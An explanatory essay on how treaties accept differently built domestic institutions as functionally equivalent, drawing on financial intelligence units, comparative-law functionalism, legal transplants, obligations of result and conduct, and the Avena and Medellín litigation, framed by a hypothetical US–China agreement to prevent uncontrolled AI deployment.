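# Functional Equivalence of Domestic Institutions in International Agreements

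## How can different institutions serve the same treaty objective?

Two institutions are functionally equivalent when they differ in form but perform the same stated function to the required standard. The idea began as a method in comparative law, and treaty negotiators have since borrowed it so that states with different constitutions can take on the same commitment while keeping their own agencies, courts and procedures.

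Suppose two governments want to prevent the same catastrophe, such as the release of an AI system that nobody can reliably restrict or stop. One governs through legislation, independent agencies and courts that can overrule ministers. The other governs through ministries that answer to a ruling party, and its courts do not overrule the party. Neither will rebuild its constitution for one agreement. The United States and China are in roughly this position. On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries' approaches "will not always converge", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But nine days later, their presidents agreed that humans should take part in any military decision an AI system makes, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*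 (2026).

### Objective, function and implementing institution

Governments can agree or disagree about a treaty at three levels. The objective is what they undertake to bring about or prevent. A function is a task that somebody has to perform to meet the objective. The implementing institution is the domestic law, agency, court or practice through which a party performs the function.

Suppose a treaty's objective is to prevent uncontrolled deployment, meaning the use of an AI system whose actions its developer and government cannot reliably restrict or stop. The necessary functions would include finding out about serious incidents, ordering a developer to halt, and checking that it did. In one country, a statute might require developers to report incidents to a regulator, which then asks a judge for an injunction. In the other, a ministry might receive the reports and issue the order itself,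 with ruling-party inspectors disciplining any official who fails to act on a report. The two governments agree on the objective and the functions it requires, but assign those functions to different institutions.

Agreeing on an objective alone commits governments to little. Both governments could condemn uncontrolled deployment while one of them has no official with the power to halt anything. Most of what they promise is therefore in the list of functions their institutions must perform, and so are many of their hidden disagreements. For example, they may disagree about whether "ordering a developer to halt" includes halting a project that the government itself runs. A court might be able to do that where a ministry could not, in which case the institution's independence has become part of the function.

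### How a treaty reaches domestic law

A treaty binds the state as a whole. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties must perform a treaty in good faith and may not use domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. If a parliament refuses to pass the necessary statute, the state is in breach, even if the refusal was proper under domestic law. But a treaty of this kind rarely binds companies or laboratories directly, so the state has to bind them through its own law.

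For most major treaties, a state takes on the obligations when it ratifies, not when it signs. To ratify is to formally tell the other parties that the state consents, usually after a domestic body has approved. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify. The Council of the European Union concludes agreements on the EU's behalf, often after a vote in the European Parliament.

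States after that (or before it, if they are cautious) pass implementing legislation, which turns the state's promise into duties for people and firms. These statutes and the administration that carries them out make up national implementation. How much legislation a state needs depends on its constitution. In the United Kingdom, a treaty doesn't change anyone's domestic rights or duties until Parliament legislates. The Dutch constitution gives direct effect to treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone, and ranks them above conflicting statutes. American courts apply some treaty provisions directly and apply others only after Congress legislates. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that a judgment of the International Court of Justice bound the United States internationally, but held that Texas courts had no duty to enforce it. China's constitution contains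 no general rule on the matter, so individual statutes have to settle it. The same treaty clause can therefore be enforceable law in one country the day it enters into force and have no domestic effect in another.

### How much a treaty can leave open

Drafters have some choice over how much of this variety to disturb. The designs run along a scale, from the tightest to the loosest:

- Identical rules. Under the UN convention on contracts for the international sale of goods, the same articles govern cross-border sales in every state that joins, though each state's own courts apply them.
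- Minimum standards. Members of the World Trade Organization must protect patents for at least 20 years from filing, and may do more.
- Functional equivalence. The parties name a task and a standard, and accept any institution that performs the task to that standard.
- A bare objective with free choice of means. An EU directive of 2015 on money laundering comes close to this on one point. Its Article 49 obliges member states to ensure that their authorities have "effective mechanisms" for working together, and gives no guidance on what kind, as Stroligo, Hsu and Kouts (2018), in *Financial Intelligence Units Working With Law Enforcement Authorities and Prosecutors*, point out.

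Compliance is harder to check when a treaty's requirements are less specific. A 15-year patent clearly falls short of a 20-year minimum. Deciding whether a ministry's order does the same job as a judge's injunction takes judgement and knowledge of how both countries' institutions work. If a treaty states only an objective, such as preventing a catastrophe, there may be no agreed task to check until the catastrophe has happened.

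Real agreements mix these designs, and they also change how specifically they define the institution required. In 1990 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, recommended that banks report suspicious transactions to "the competent authorities". It did not define them, so governments could choose any agency. Its 2003 revision named a particular kind of body, the financial intelligence unit. The IMF and World Bank's *Financial Intelligence Units* (2004), a handbook for governments setting one up, traces this change and explains why the units had become so different from one another by then.

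### A worked example: financial intelligence units

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as legitimate income. Because banks see the transactions and the police mostly do not, governments began to require banks to report customers' suspicious dealings, and then found that they needed a central office to read the reports. The first such offices appeared in the early 1990s, when no accepted model existed. Some governments saw the office as another way to help detectives and put it inside an investigative agency. Others wanted a buffer between banks and the police, because a bank may hesitate to give an investigator a client's name on a vague suspicion.

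In 1995 a number of these offices formed an association, the Egmont Group, named after the Brussels palace where they met. Its lawyers sent questionnaires to agencies around the world and drew a functional definition from what the answers had in common. The current text is Recommendation 29 of the Financial Action Task Force, which the charter of the Egmont Group (2025) reproduces as its own definition. It describes a national centre with three tasks, and an interpretive note spells each of them out:

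- Receiving. The unit is the central agency for reports from banks and other businesses with a duty to report. At a minimum it takes suspicious transaction reports. National law may add others, such as reports of large cash payments.
- Analysing. The unit has to add something to what it receives, both by tracing particular people, assets and transactions and by looking for wider trends.
- Passing on. The unit sends its results to the competent authorities, unprompted when it finds grounds for suspicion and also when they ask. If they ask, the unit itself decides whether to analyse the matter and whether to hand anything over.

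The note also requires the unit to be operationally independent, to keep its data secure, and to be able to go back to the reporting businesses for more information. It "does not prejudge a country's choice for a particular model", and states have made different choices about where to put the unit. The table combines the reasons and drawbacks in the 2004 handbook with the latest count, from the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026). The count covers the 139 of the group's 182 members that answered a survey.

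| Model | Where the unit sits | Why a state might choose it | Known drawback | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Often a finance ministry, central bank or regulator | Banks report more readily to a neutral body | Freezing money or arresting a suspect may take longer | 102 |
| Law enforcement | Police or another investigative agency | Existing powers, quick reaction | Banks may hold back transactions that are no more than suspicious | 18 |
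| Judicial | Usually a prosecutor's office | Distance from politicians, immediate use of judicial powers | Exchanging information with other kinds of unit may be difficult | 2 |
| Hybrid | A mixture of these | An attempt to combine their advantages | None listed | 17 |

Two units described in the handbook both received, analysed and passed on reports, but they differed in size, powers and place in government. Slovenia's was an office of the finance ministry with a director, 14 professionals and two administrative staff. In 2003 it received 79 suspicious transaction reports and some 31,000 reports of large cash transactions, and it could freeze a transaction for up to 72 hours. Britain's was a division of the National Criminal Intelligence Service with a staff of 120. It received about 100,000 reports of suspicious activity that year and could withhold consent to a reported transaction for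 up to seven days.

The definition leaves open what powers a unit has, as well as where it is housed. Of the 139 units in the Egmont Group survey, 97 can suspend a transaction, 70 supervise the businesses that report to them, 58 can freeze assets and 22 conduct criminal investigations or prosecutions. None of these powers is part of the three tasks in the definition. Two units can therefore both satisfy it even if only one of them can stop a payment. In the other country, another body has to do so, or nobody does. A treaty on a dangerous technology would have the same gap if it copied this model and listed only the handling of reports.

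The example is a limited precedent for treaties because little of its force comes from treaty law. The UN conventions against organised crime and against corruption, whose texts Stroligo and colleagues reprint, oblige each party only to "consider the establishment" of a unit. The Task Force's recommendations are not a treaty, and the Egmont charter binds the agencies that join. The EU went further with a binding decision in 2000. According to the IMF and World Bank, it adopted the Egmont definition and required that a unit's functions, including exchanging information with other members' units, should not be affected by whether it is an administrative, police or judicial body.

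There is some evidence that a unit's institutional model affects its work less than one might expect. In a survey begun in December 2015, Stroligo and colleagues contacted 151 units and received answers from 91. Nearly all could obtain information from the police and customs, but 4 of 15 police units had no authority to collect it from the tax authorities, and 18 of 59 administrative units could not collect it from the intelligence services. Still, they concluded that a unit's type does not dictate which agencies it can draw on, and found that small and medium-sized units generally had fewer sources than large ones. This support is modest because the units described their legal powers rather than what they obtain in practice, and the sample of police units was small. However, the Egmont Group's charter lists "the very nature of the FIUs themselves" among the possible obstacles to cooperation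 between them.

The group has also begun to restrict some of the freedom it left. A unit may still sit inside a larger authority, but in November 2025 the members endorsed 18 independence requirements that are as binding as the definition. Existing members have until 30 November 2028 to meet them. A unit inside a larger agency must have its own servers and premises, and its parent agency may not reassign its staff unless the head of the unit agrees. The process for appointing that head must be apolitical and merit-based.

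These rules concern organisation, but their justification is functional, since a unit whose minister can reassign its analysts does not really decide whom to inform. The reasoning seems sound, but it creates a problem for the kind of agreement described at the start of this section. A state whose ruling party fills senior posts would probably struggle to show that an appointment was apolitical, however well its unit handled the reports.

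### Who judges, and by what test?

A government's own word that its institution is equivalent will not satisfy the other governments, so someone else has to judge. For financial intelligence units, the judges are mainly their peers. The heads of the existing units decide whether to recognise a new one, and the Egmont Group can suspend or expel a member that breaks its charter. The Financial Action Task Force separately reviews whole countries. Peers have some leverage because the units need one another's information, and membership gives them access to the group's secure network for exchanging it. Rival governments with a dangerous technology might have much less they wish to share, and might not accept each other as judges.

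The other open question is how to test equivalence. Assessors can check whether the required laws and bodies exist, or they can examine what those laws and bodies accomplish. Under the last of the 18 requirements, assessors should examine how a unit's governance works in practice as well as on paper, because the people in a unit can later undermine a sound structure. Even a well-run unit depends on others. The Egmont Group's *EUII Group Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026), which compares countries in one of the group's two European regions, found recurring problems with poor-quality reports, limited resources and police who made inconsistent use of what the units sent them. A country with these problems would pass a test of whether it has a unit that receives, analyses and passes on reports, but might well fail a test of whether the reports lead to investigations.

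## When does comparative law treat two institutions as equivalent?

Comparative lawyers using the functional method treat two institutions as equivalent if both address the same social problem, even if the institutions are built differently. Lawyers had been looking for such equivalents for about seventy years before the Egmont Group sent out its questionnaires.

The German jurist Ernst Rabel devised the functional method in the 1920s for two practical purposes (Brand 2007, *Conceptual Comparisons*). The first was to help courts decide which country's law governed a cross-border dispute. The answer depended on whether they classed the dispute as a matter of, say, contract or family law, and countries drew those categories differently. The second was to develop a uniform law for international sales. Rabel thought that if lawyers ignored each country's legal constructions and compared only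 the laws' actual consequences, a common or best solution would emerge. His student Max Rheinstein extended the approach to comparative law in general. Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz then gave it its standard form in a textbook first published between 1969 and 1971.

### The method, step by step

Buying land is a convenient example because countries protect buyers in very different ways. The details come from Kronke's *The "Functional Approach" in Comparative Law, Private International Law and Transnational Commercial*.

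1. State the problem without using any one system's legal concepts. "How does your land register protect buyers?" assumes that there is a register. "What protects a buyer if a stranger turns up with a better claim to the land?" makes sense anywhere.
2. Find whatever answers the problem in each system. Some countries keep a register whose entries a buyer can rely on. In parts of the common-law world (the legal tradition that grew out of England's), the buyer's lawyer instead checks the old deeds for an unbroken chain of ownership, or the buyer takes out insurance against rival claims. Zweigert wanted comparatists to include answers from outside the law as well.
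3. Compare the answers. The comparatist sets aside doctrinal labels, lists what is similar and different in the results, and tries to explain it.
4. Evaluate them. In the research that Kronke describes, registers came out slightly ahead, depending on such things as population density and how often land changes hands.

Zweigert also wanted comparatists to restate their findings in a vocabulary that belongs to no single system. For example, in some countries ownership of goods passes when buyer and seller agree, and in others when the seller hands the goods over. In *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*, Michaels (2006) notes that courts in both groups of countries still decide particular cases in remarkably similar ways. He describes the results in three rules: agreement is enough between buyer and seller, the buyer needs possession against outsiders, and an outsider who knew about the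 sale has to accept it. Defining a financial intelligence unit by what it receives, analyses and passes on is the same kind of restatement.

### Consideration and the notary

Every legal system has to separate promises that people mean to be binding from those they make casually. English law does much of this through the doctrine of consideration, under which a court enforces a promise only if the other side gives or promises something in return. German law has no such doctrine, but it requires certain risky promises to take a particular form, which for some is a notary's record. Max-EuP's *Comparative Law*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, uses consideration and German form requirements as its example of functional equivalence, because both guard against hasty contracts and show that a promise was serious.

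Suppose an uncle tells his niece over dinner that he will give her 10,000 euros next year, then changes his mind. An English court would not enforce the promise because she gave nothing in return, and a German court would not enforce it because no notary recorded it. He could have bound himself by signing a deed in front of a witness in England or by going to a notary in Germany. The English counterpart of the notary is therefore consideration and the deed together, and a researcher who looked up only "consideration" would miss the deed.

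Suppose a niece agrees to buy her uncle's house. Her price counts as consideration even if it is absurd, because English courts do not ask whether an exchange is fair. The English doctrine of consideration therefore does not make either of them pause before committing, though a separate statute requires a signed document. In Germany, the sale needs a notary, who must explain the legal consequences to both of them and who produces an authoritative record. Consideration does not provide that advice or record.

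English courts have also used consideration to control changes to existing contracts, a function the notary does not serve. In *Stilk v Myrick* (1809), the court refused to enforce a captain's promise of extra wages to sailors who already had a duty to sail the ship home, because they had given nothing new in return. English judges have since relaxed the rule, but consideration still gives them some control over renegotiated contracts. German law requires nothing in return for such a change and deals with extortion through its rules on threats.

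Consideration and notarial form are equivalent for filtering out casual promises of gifts, but a country that replaced one with the other would leave several other functions unfulfilled.

### The presumption of similarity

Zweigert and Kötz presumed that legal systems reach the same or very similar practical results, however much their histories and concepts differ. They used this presumption partly as a check on the researcher. Someone who finds that two systems reach opposite results, or that one has no answer, should recheck whether the question was free of local concepts and whether the search was wide enough. The presumption is sensible as advice on searching. For example, it would lead a German lawyer to discover the English deed after finding that no English notary does a German notary's job.

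The presumption of similarity, taken as a claim about the world, has attracted more criticism than almost anything else in comparative law. One complaint is that researchers should try to refute a hypothesis, but those who rely on the presumption keep looking when they find differences and may stop once they find similar results. Others object that legal systems look similar only after the comparatist has disregarded everything culturally distinctive about them. Zweigert and Kötz limited the presumption to areas of law that moral views do not strongly influence, such as contract. Brand replies that they gave no way of telling which areas those are, and that policies such as consumer protection now influence contract law too.

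Michaels defends a much narrower version of the presumption. He points out that Zweigert was writing after a war fought over supposedly insurmountable differences between peoples, when most lawyers presumed difference. More importantly, he thinks the word "similarity" is misleading. Accident victims can get compensation from the person who injured them, through tort law (the law of civil wrongs), or from an insurance scheme. Both solve the problem of compensation, but they differ in nearly everything else, including how far they deter carelessness and how much litigation they cause. So the presumption is only that institutions which solve the same problem are alike in solving it.

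That makes the presumption true only by definition, so it gives no reason to believe that a particular country has any institution that addresses the problem. A treaty inspector who assumed that every government must have some means of halting a dangerous project would keep reinterpreting what he saw until he found one. The government should have to show him its institution.

### What does "function" mean?

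Michaels also argues that comparatists have been using one word for several incompatible ideas. He finds seven concepts of function across philosophy, the social sciences and law, and thinks that the functional method has borrowed from all of them:

- Finalism. An institution's function is its inherent purpose, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. If many countries solve a problem alike, that hints at a naturally correct solution.
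- Adaptionism. Institutions adapt to a society's needs, and the best adapted survive. Nineteenth-century writers took this from theories of evolution.
- Classical functionalism. The sociologist Émile Durkheim separated what an institution does for society from the reasons people had for creating it.
- Instrumentalism. Law is a tool, and its function is whatever goal the lawmaker sets.
- Refined functionalism. The sociologist Robert Merton turned Durkheim's assumptions into hypotheses that researchers have to test.
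- Epistemological functionalism. The philosopher Ernst Cassirer held that we understand things through their relations to something else, and do not need to find their essence.
- Equivalence functionalism. An institution is one possible response to a problem, and others could have served.

Mixing different concepts of functionalism causes mistakes. A law's effects can differ from the lawmaker's goal, so a comparatist who moves from instrumentalism to classical functionalism without noticing may wrongly infer the effects from the goal.

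Michaels proposes to rebuild the method on the last concept, which he considers the most robust. Most of that concept comes from two sociologists. Merton distinguished manifest functions, which the participants intend and recognise, from latent ones, which they do not. He also denied that any particular institution is indispensable, since several "functional substitutes" may serve even a need that every society must meet. Niklas Luhmann, drawing on Merton and Cassirer, concluded that a society picks one of several solutions that would have worked, and that this choice is part of what makes the society distinctive.

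Michaels borrows a notation from Cassirer to make this precise. The problem *a* is held constant, *x* is the legal system, and *y* is the institution with which that system responds to *a*. French law and its institution form one member of the series, and German law and its institution form another. The members share the problem and the ability to respond to it, and the comparatist can try to explain the differences between the institutions by the differences between the systems. This equivalence version of functionalism does not require her to claim that the problem caused the institution to exist or that the institution is the right one, the two claims that had brought functionalism into disrepute in sociology.

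A finding of equivalence depends on three separate relations, and a critic can dispute any of them. The problems in the two societies have to be similar, each institution has to respond to the problem in its own society, and the two institutions have to be equivalent in that respect. Michaels admits that the method is somewhat circular, because comparatists identify problems by looking at institutions and then identify the institutions' functions by looking at the problems. He accepts this because he regards the method as a way of interpreting legal systems, whose results others may challenge, and does not claim that it is a science.

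### Why the method cannot pick a winner

On this reconstruction, the method is useful for understanding and comparing laws but poorly suited to ranking or unifying them. Zweigert, by contrast, saw functional comparison as a search for the better solution.

Ranking equivalent institutions is difficult partly because, if two institutions are of equal value for a function, that function can't be used to decide which is better. The comparatist has to judge them by their costs or their other effects instead. Michaels gives the example of car accidents, where New Zealand compensates victims through an insurance system and England does so through tort law. New Zealand's system is arguably better at compensation because it costs less to run, while England's arguably gives drivers more reason to be careful. But New Zealand may deter bad driving through its criminal law, so the comparatist has to count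 that as well, along with the cost of the criminal courts. The comparison of two institutions thus expands into a comparison of two entire legal systems.

This analysis also weakens the case for uniform law. If two countries' laws already produce equivalent results, replacing both with a single text brings mostly formal improvements, while lawyers must learn new rules and the new text may disrupt the institutions around it. Michaels observes that lawmakers now often prefer equivalence to uniformity, as in EU directives and the OECD's convention against bribery.

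His analysis does contain one argument for more uniformity. One country may protect a widow through inheritance law and another through family law. Each arrangement works on its own, but if a couple has lived in both countries, a court may apply the inheritance law of one and the family law of the other, which could leave the widow with double protection or none. A treaty on dangerous technology could have the same problem. If one party controlled AI developers by licensing the training of models and another by restricting their release, either approach might be adequate at home, but a company that trained its model in the second country and released it in the first would escape both.

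Comparison cannot supply the function or the standard, so a treaty's drafters have to write both into the text. Michaels cites a Californian case that shows how this can work. State law required employers to buy workers' compensation insurance from a Californian insurer, and a French company already had cover from a French one. The court of appeal excused the company because it took the rule's purpose to be adequate insurance with a solvent insurer, which the French policy provided. The court could reach a decision because it had identified both a function (insuring employers) and a standard for performing it (adequate cover from an insurer that can pay).

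Under Michaels's definition, two institutions are either equivalent or not, but institutions can perform the same task more or less well. A ministry that can halt a project within a day and another country's courts that need three months both "halt projects". Whether they are equivalent depends on how much time the parties think they have. Drafters also have to list every function they care about, or they will leave gaps like the one in the definition of a financial intelligence unit.

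### Objections to the method

Critics object first to how comparatists choose the problem. In an influential 1985 attack on the method, Günter Frankenberg argued that comparatists carry the outlook of their own legal system into a comparison they present as neutral. Brand similarly argues that a social problem consists of facts plus a judgement that somebody ought to do something about them, and that countries judge differently. For example, only some legal systems treat marriage between second cousins as a problem.

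Michaels largely concedes this. In his version, the comparatist chooses a perspective and offers one interpretation among several, so she need not claim to be neutral. This creates few problems for a scholar but more for negotiators, because a powerful state could describe the function in terms that only its own institutions satisfy. Defining the function as "independent judicial review of halt orders" would exclude a country whose courts do not overrule ministers, but defining it as "correcting mistaken halt orders within a week" might not. In a treaty, though, other governments can see the choice and refuse it.

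Brand's more damaging objections concern what the method leaves out. Some laws solve nothing: he thinks German legislators passed rules on fighting dogs in 2000 mainly to be seen doing something, and a government might set up a treaty institution for the same reason. Other institutions do several things at once. A contract secures the parties' expectations everywhere, but in a market economy it also lets them run their own affairs, while in a planned economy it carries out the plan. The labour lawyer Folke Schmidt counted five functions of collective labour agreements. Kronke, who is generally enthusiastic about the method, lists them and adds that American unions and employers do not look to their agreements for one of the five, cooperation between the two sides.

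Merton's point that evidence must settle whether an institution performs a function is a good reply to the first of these objections. But it removes one of the method's attractions, because Brand says that functionalists adopted their presumptions partly to avoid large empirical investigations. The objection about multiple functions is harder to answer. Equivalence for one function does not establish equivalence for the others, as the examples of the notary and the sailors showed, so a comparatist can only examine more functions, one at a time.

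Pierre Legrand, the leading advocate of studying law as culture, rejects functional comparison entirely. On Brand's account of this school, each legal culture is a unique product of its history, and outsiders cannot translate it into their own terms without a deep understanding of the society around it. If this were strictly true, no government could judge another's institutions. Brand is also critical of functionalism, but he thinks that complete immersion in a foreign legal culture is an illusion, and that outsiders often notice assumptions too familiar for insiders to see. Max-EuP likewise considers the functional and cultural approaches closer than the dispute between them suggests, since both look past the text of the law to its role in society.

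A trade dispute from the 1980s supports this more moderate view. The Europeans complained that the Japanese government was effectively preventing its semiconductor companies from exporting below certain costs. Japan answered that it was only monitoring the companies, which was not a restriction. According to Michaels, the panel that decided the case under the world trade rules of the time held that a measure's formal character was irrelevant if it operated like a mandatory restriction. Japanese companies treated even non-binding government measures as binding. The panel needed some knowledge of Japanese legal culture to see this, and that knowledge allowed it to compare an informal practice with a formal rule.

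Brand concludes that functionalism is too limited to be the model for all comparative study, partly because Rabel built it as a specialised tool for specific problems, though he grants that it still has valuable applications. This is rather encouraging for treaties, because negotiators who have agreed on a problem and want to know whether two institutions deal with it are much closer to Rabel's original use than to a general theory of law.

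### What happens when countries copy the form

Instead of accepting different institutions, every party could adopt the same ones. This has a long history, since many countries took their codes and courts from elsewhere. Lawyers call the results legal transplants and disagree about how well they work. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt, in *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*, names Legrand as the most vocal sceptic. At the other extreme, early editions of the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports suggested that in the manner of regulation "one size often fits all", as Michaels recounts in *The Functionalism of Legal Origins*.

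Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, tested whether the way a country received its law affects how well its legal institutions work. They classed ten of the 49 non-socialist countries in their sample as origins, which had developed their formal legal order mainly at home: England, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland, the United States and four Nordic countries. The other 39 were transplants, which had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

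They then classed a transplant as receptive if the country had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or its population already knew the law's basic principles. Japan was receptive because its reformers adapted what they borrowed. They drafted codes on the French model, switched largely to the German one for the final civil code, and left room for local custom. Territories that British settlers dominated were receptive because the settlers already knew the English law they brought with them. The remaining 28 countries were unreceptive. Colombia, for instance, copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly and made its few changes without understanding how they would affect business.

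Berkowitz and colleagues measured how well legal institutions worked, which they called legality, by combining five survey ratings from 1980 to 1995. The ratings covered the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, the risk that a government would seize property, and the risk that it would repudiate contracts. Each rating ran from zero to ten, and the weighted index has a maximum of about 22. Their regression controlled for a country's legal family (English, French, German or Scandinavian) and for membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

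Unreceptive transplants scored about 3.0 points lower on the index than origins, or 70 per cent of a standard deviation. French law was associated with a score 2.1 points lower. Receptive transplants scored about the same as origins, with no statistically detectable difference. The transplant effect showed no direct link with national income, but through weaker legality it was associated with income per head roughly 63 per cent lower, a figure converted from a logarithmic estimate.

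Berkowitz and colleagues also compared how well the different groups' statutes protected shareholders and creditors, and found no significant difference in 19 of 22 comparisons. Countries with similar protections on paper had institutions of very different quality, so the gap did not come from the texts. The researchers argue that a rule works only if people understand it and have a reason to use it, and if judges and lawyers understand the ideas behind it. In early twentieth-century China, for example, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but continued to operate as unincorporated family businesses.

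The study is decent evidence against expecting copied institutions to perform as they did at home, but weaker evidence about the cause. Only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants belonged to the OECD by the beginning of 1994, compared with 18 of the other 21 countries, so the effect of transplantation is hard to separate from other differences between the two groups. Colonial rule, which imposed much of the law in the unreceptive countries, could also have damaged their institutions in other ways. The receptive group includes both countries that adapted foreign law and countries whose settlers brought it with them, so the figures do not isolate the effect of adaptation.

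A treaty that required every party to use the same model of regulator would run the risk that Berkowitz and colleagues describe, particularly in countries that had no part in designing that model. Letting each party choose its own institution avoids that risk but doesn't guarantee that the institution will work. The study compared ways of receiving foreign law and did not test whether home-grown institutions could meet an outside standard.

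## How can international law bind a state to a result and leave it the means?

Drafters who do not want every party to copy the same institution can require each state to achieve a result and let it choose how. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is a clear example. Under it, a directive (one of the EU's main kinds of legislation) binds each member state "as to the result to be achieved", but "shall leave to the national authorities the choice of form and methods".

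How much choice a state has depends on what counts as the result. A 1980 directive limited sulphur dioxide in the air, and Germany implemented it through a technical circular to its officials. Germany argued that its practice complied with the directive, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 1991 because people could not tell from a circular what rights they had or be sure they could enforce them. The Court counted enforceable rights as part of the result, so a circular was not enough even if officials followed it.

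Letting states choose the means can also leave no institution responsible. Another 1980 directive required member states to guarantee the unpaid wages of workers whose employers became insolvent, but let each state decide which institution would pay. Italy set up no guarantee scheme. In *Francovich* (1991), the Court of Justice held that unpaid Italian workers could not claim their wages under the directive itself, because it did not identify the institution that owed them the money. The Court instead ruled that a state must compensate people harmed by its failure to implement a directive. Most treaties have no court that can impose this liability.

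### Result and conduct

An obligation of result is a duty to achieve a specified outcome, and an obligation of conduct is a duty to make a specified kind of effort. The distinction comes from French private law. A carrier promises that the parcel will arrive, so the customer only has to show that it didn't. A doctor promises only proper care, so a patient who stays ill has to show that the doctor was careless.

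Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist, tried to write a version of this into the general law on when states are responsible for breaking their obligations. He was special rapporteur for the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law. The Commission's guide to his work lists separate draft articles on obligations to follow a specific course of conduct, to achieve a particular result, and to prevent an event. The Commission provisionally adopted them in 1977 and 1978.

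In Ago's scheme, a state broke an obligation of conduct as soon as it departed from the steps the treaty prescribed, but it broke an obligation of result only if its chosen means failed. Some obligations allowed the state a second attempt to achieve the original result or an equivalent one. For example, if a tax office wrongly seized a foreigner's property and a court then returned it, the state might never have been in breach.

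Dupuy (1999), in *Reviewing the difficulties of codification*, objected that Ago had borrowed the civil lawyers' terms and reversed their meaning:

| | French private law | Ago's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation of conduct | Make a proper effort | Take exactly the steps prescribed |
| Obligation of result | Deliver the outcome | Reach the outcome by any means |
| Usually the stricter | Result | Conduct |

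The disagreement was about substance as well as terminology. A state may have a duty to take reasonable care to protect a foreign embassy from a mob. A French lawyer would call this an obligation of conduct, but Ago could not, because the duty prescribes no particular steps. His draft had no obvious place for duties of reasonable effort, which are among the most common duties that states accept regarding the conduct of private people.

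The International Law Commission dropped Ago's categories from the final articles on state responsibility, which it adopted in August 2001. The Commission explains in its commentary that it kept only classifications that had distinct consequences for responsibility, and this one had none. At most, the distinction "may assist in ascertaining when a breach has occurred". The articles are not a treaty. Bodansky and Crook note in *Introduction and Overview* that the UN General Assembly only commended them to governments, though international courts cite many of them as customary law.

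The Commission's commentary cites *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), in which the European Court of Human Rights used both ideas. An Italian court had convicted Mr Colozza in his absence after the authorities failed to find him at his old address. The European judges said that Italy could choose its means and that their task was to decide whether it had achieved the required result, a fair trial. To decide that, however, they examined Italy's efforts to find him and noted that the Rome police had found his new address in connection with another case.

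The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, took a similar approach in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It still found the distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result useful, but considered that one obligation may have features of both and that neither kind is automatically more onerous. Under the climate treaties, publishing an inventory of emissions is an obligation of result, while cooperating to develop cleaner technologies is one of conduct. The court also said that a state with an obligation of result to "adopt national policies" on emissions does not comply by adopting just any policy as a formality, because the policy has to be capable of achieving the goal.

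### Two rules against domestic excuses

If a state can choose its own means, it may be tempted to blame those means when they fail. Two general rules prevent this.

Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The one exception, in Article 46, lets a state challenge the validity of its consent to the treaty, but only if that consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles apply the same principle after a breach, so a state cannot use its domestic law to justify not making reparation.

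The other rule is attribution, set out in Article 4 of the 2001 articles. The conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state, whether the organ legislates, governs or judges, and whether it belongs to the central government or to a province. A government therefore cannot avoid responsibility for what its courts do on the ground that they are independent. In 1999, when Arizona was about to execute a German national, the International Court of Justice said that Arizona's governor had to act in conformity with the international undertakings of the United States.

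Both rules settle who is responsible once a state has failed to meet an obligation, but they do not give any official the power to meet it, as the next case shows.

### Avena, from judgment to execution

The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States joined in 1969, requires police who arrest a foreigner to tell him without delay that he may have his consulate notified. In 2003 Mexico sued the United States over Mexicans on death row in several American states who had not received this information. The International Court of Justice ruled largely in Mexico's favor in *Avena and Others (Judgment)* (2004). It found, among other things, that the United States had failed to enable consular officers to communicate with and visit their nationals in 49 cases, and had failed to enable the officers to arrange lawyers for them in 34 cases.

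Mexico wanted the convictions and sentences annulled. The International Court of Justice (2004) instead obliged the United States, by fourteen votes to one, to provide "review and reconsideration" of them "by means of its own choosing".

The Court limited that choice. Whoever carried out the review had to take full account of the treaty violation and ask whether it had harmed the defendant's case. The review had to be judicial, and the clemency procedures then in use, by which a governor or board may spare a prisoner, were not enough on their own. American courts also could not refuse the review under their "procedural default" rule, which stops a defendant from raising a claim he should have raised earlier. The judgment defined the review's function and standard fairly precisely, but left open which courts would perform it and under what domestic law.

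In 2005 President George W. Bush chose a memorandum as the means of compliance. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, it instructed state courts to give effect to the judgment for the 51 Mexicans it covered. Around the same time, the United States withdrew from the protocol that had given the International Court jurisdiction. The withdrawal prevented similar lawsuits in future but did not cancel the duty to comply in this case.

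One of the 51 was José Ernesto Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death for taking part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls. The Texas courts refused to reopen his case, and he appealed. In *Medellín v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2008) gave two reasons why the Texas courts had no duty to enforce the judgment:

- In the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise that the political branches would act later, and not as an instruction to American judges.
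- The president could not fill the gap alone. Turning such a promise into law that binds state courts was a job for Congress.

In June 2008 Mexico asked the International Court to interpret the original judgment. On 16 July the Court ordered the United States to take all measures necessary to ensure that Texas did not execute Medellín and four others while the request was pending, unless they had received their review. A bill introduced in Congress would have given the prisoners a right to a hearing, but it did not pass. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August, more than four years after the *Avena* judgment.

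In its final ruling in January 2009, the Court found that the United States had breached the July order. It rejected Mexico's request for an interpretation because *Avena* had not decided whether American courts must apply the judgment directly. The United States had an obligation of result that it had to perform unconditionally, but it could choose the means, which could include passing legislation within a reasonable time. If those means failed, it had to turn quickly to others that worked.

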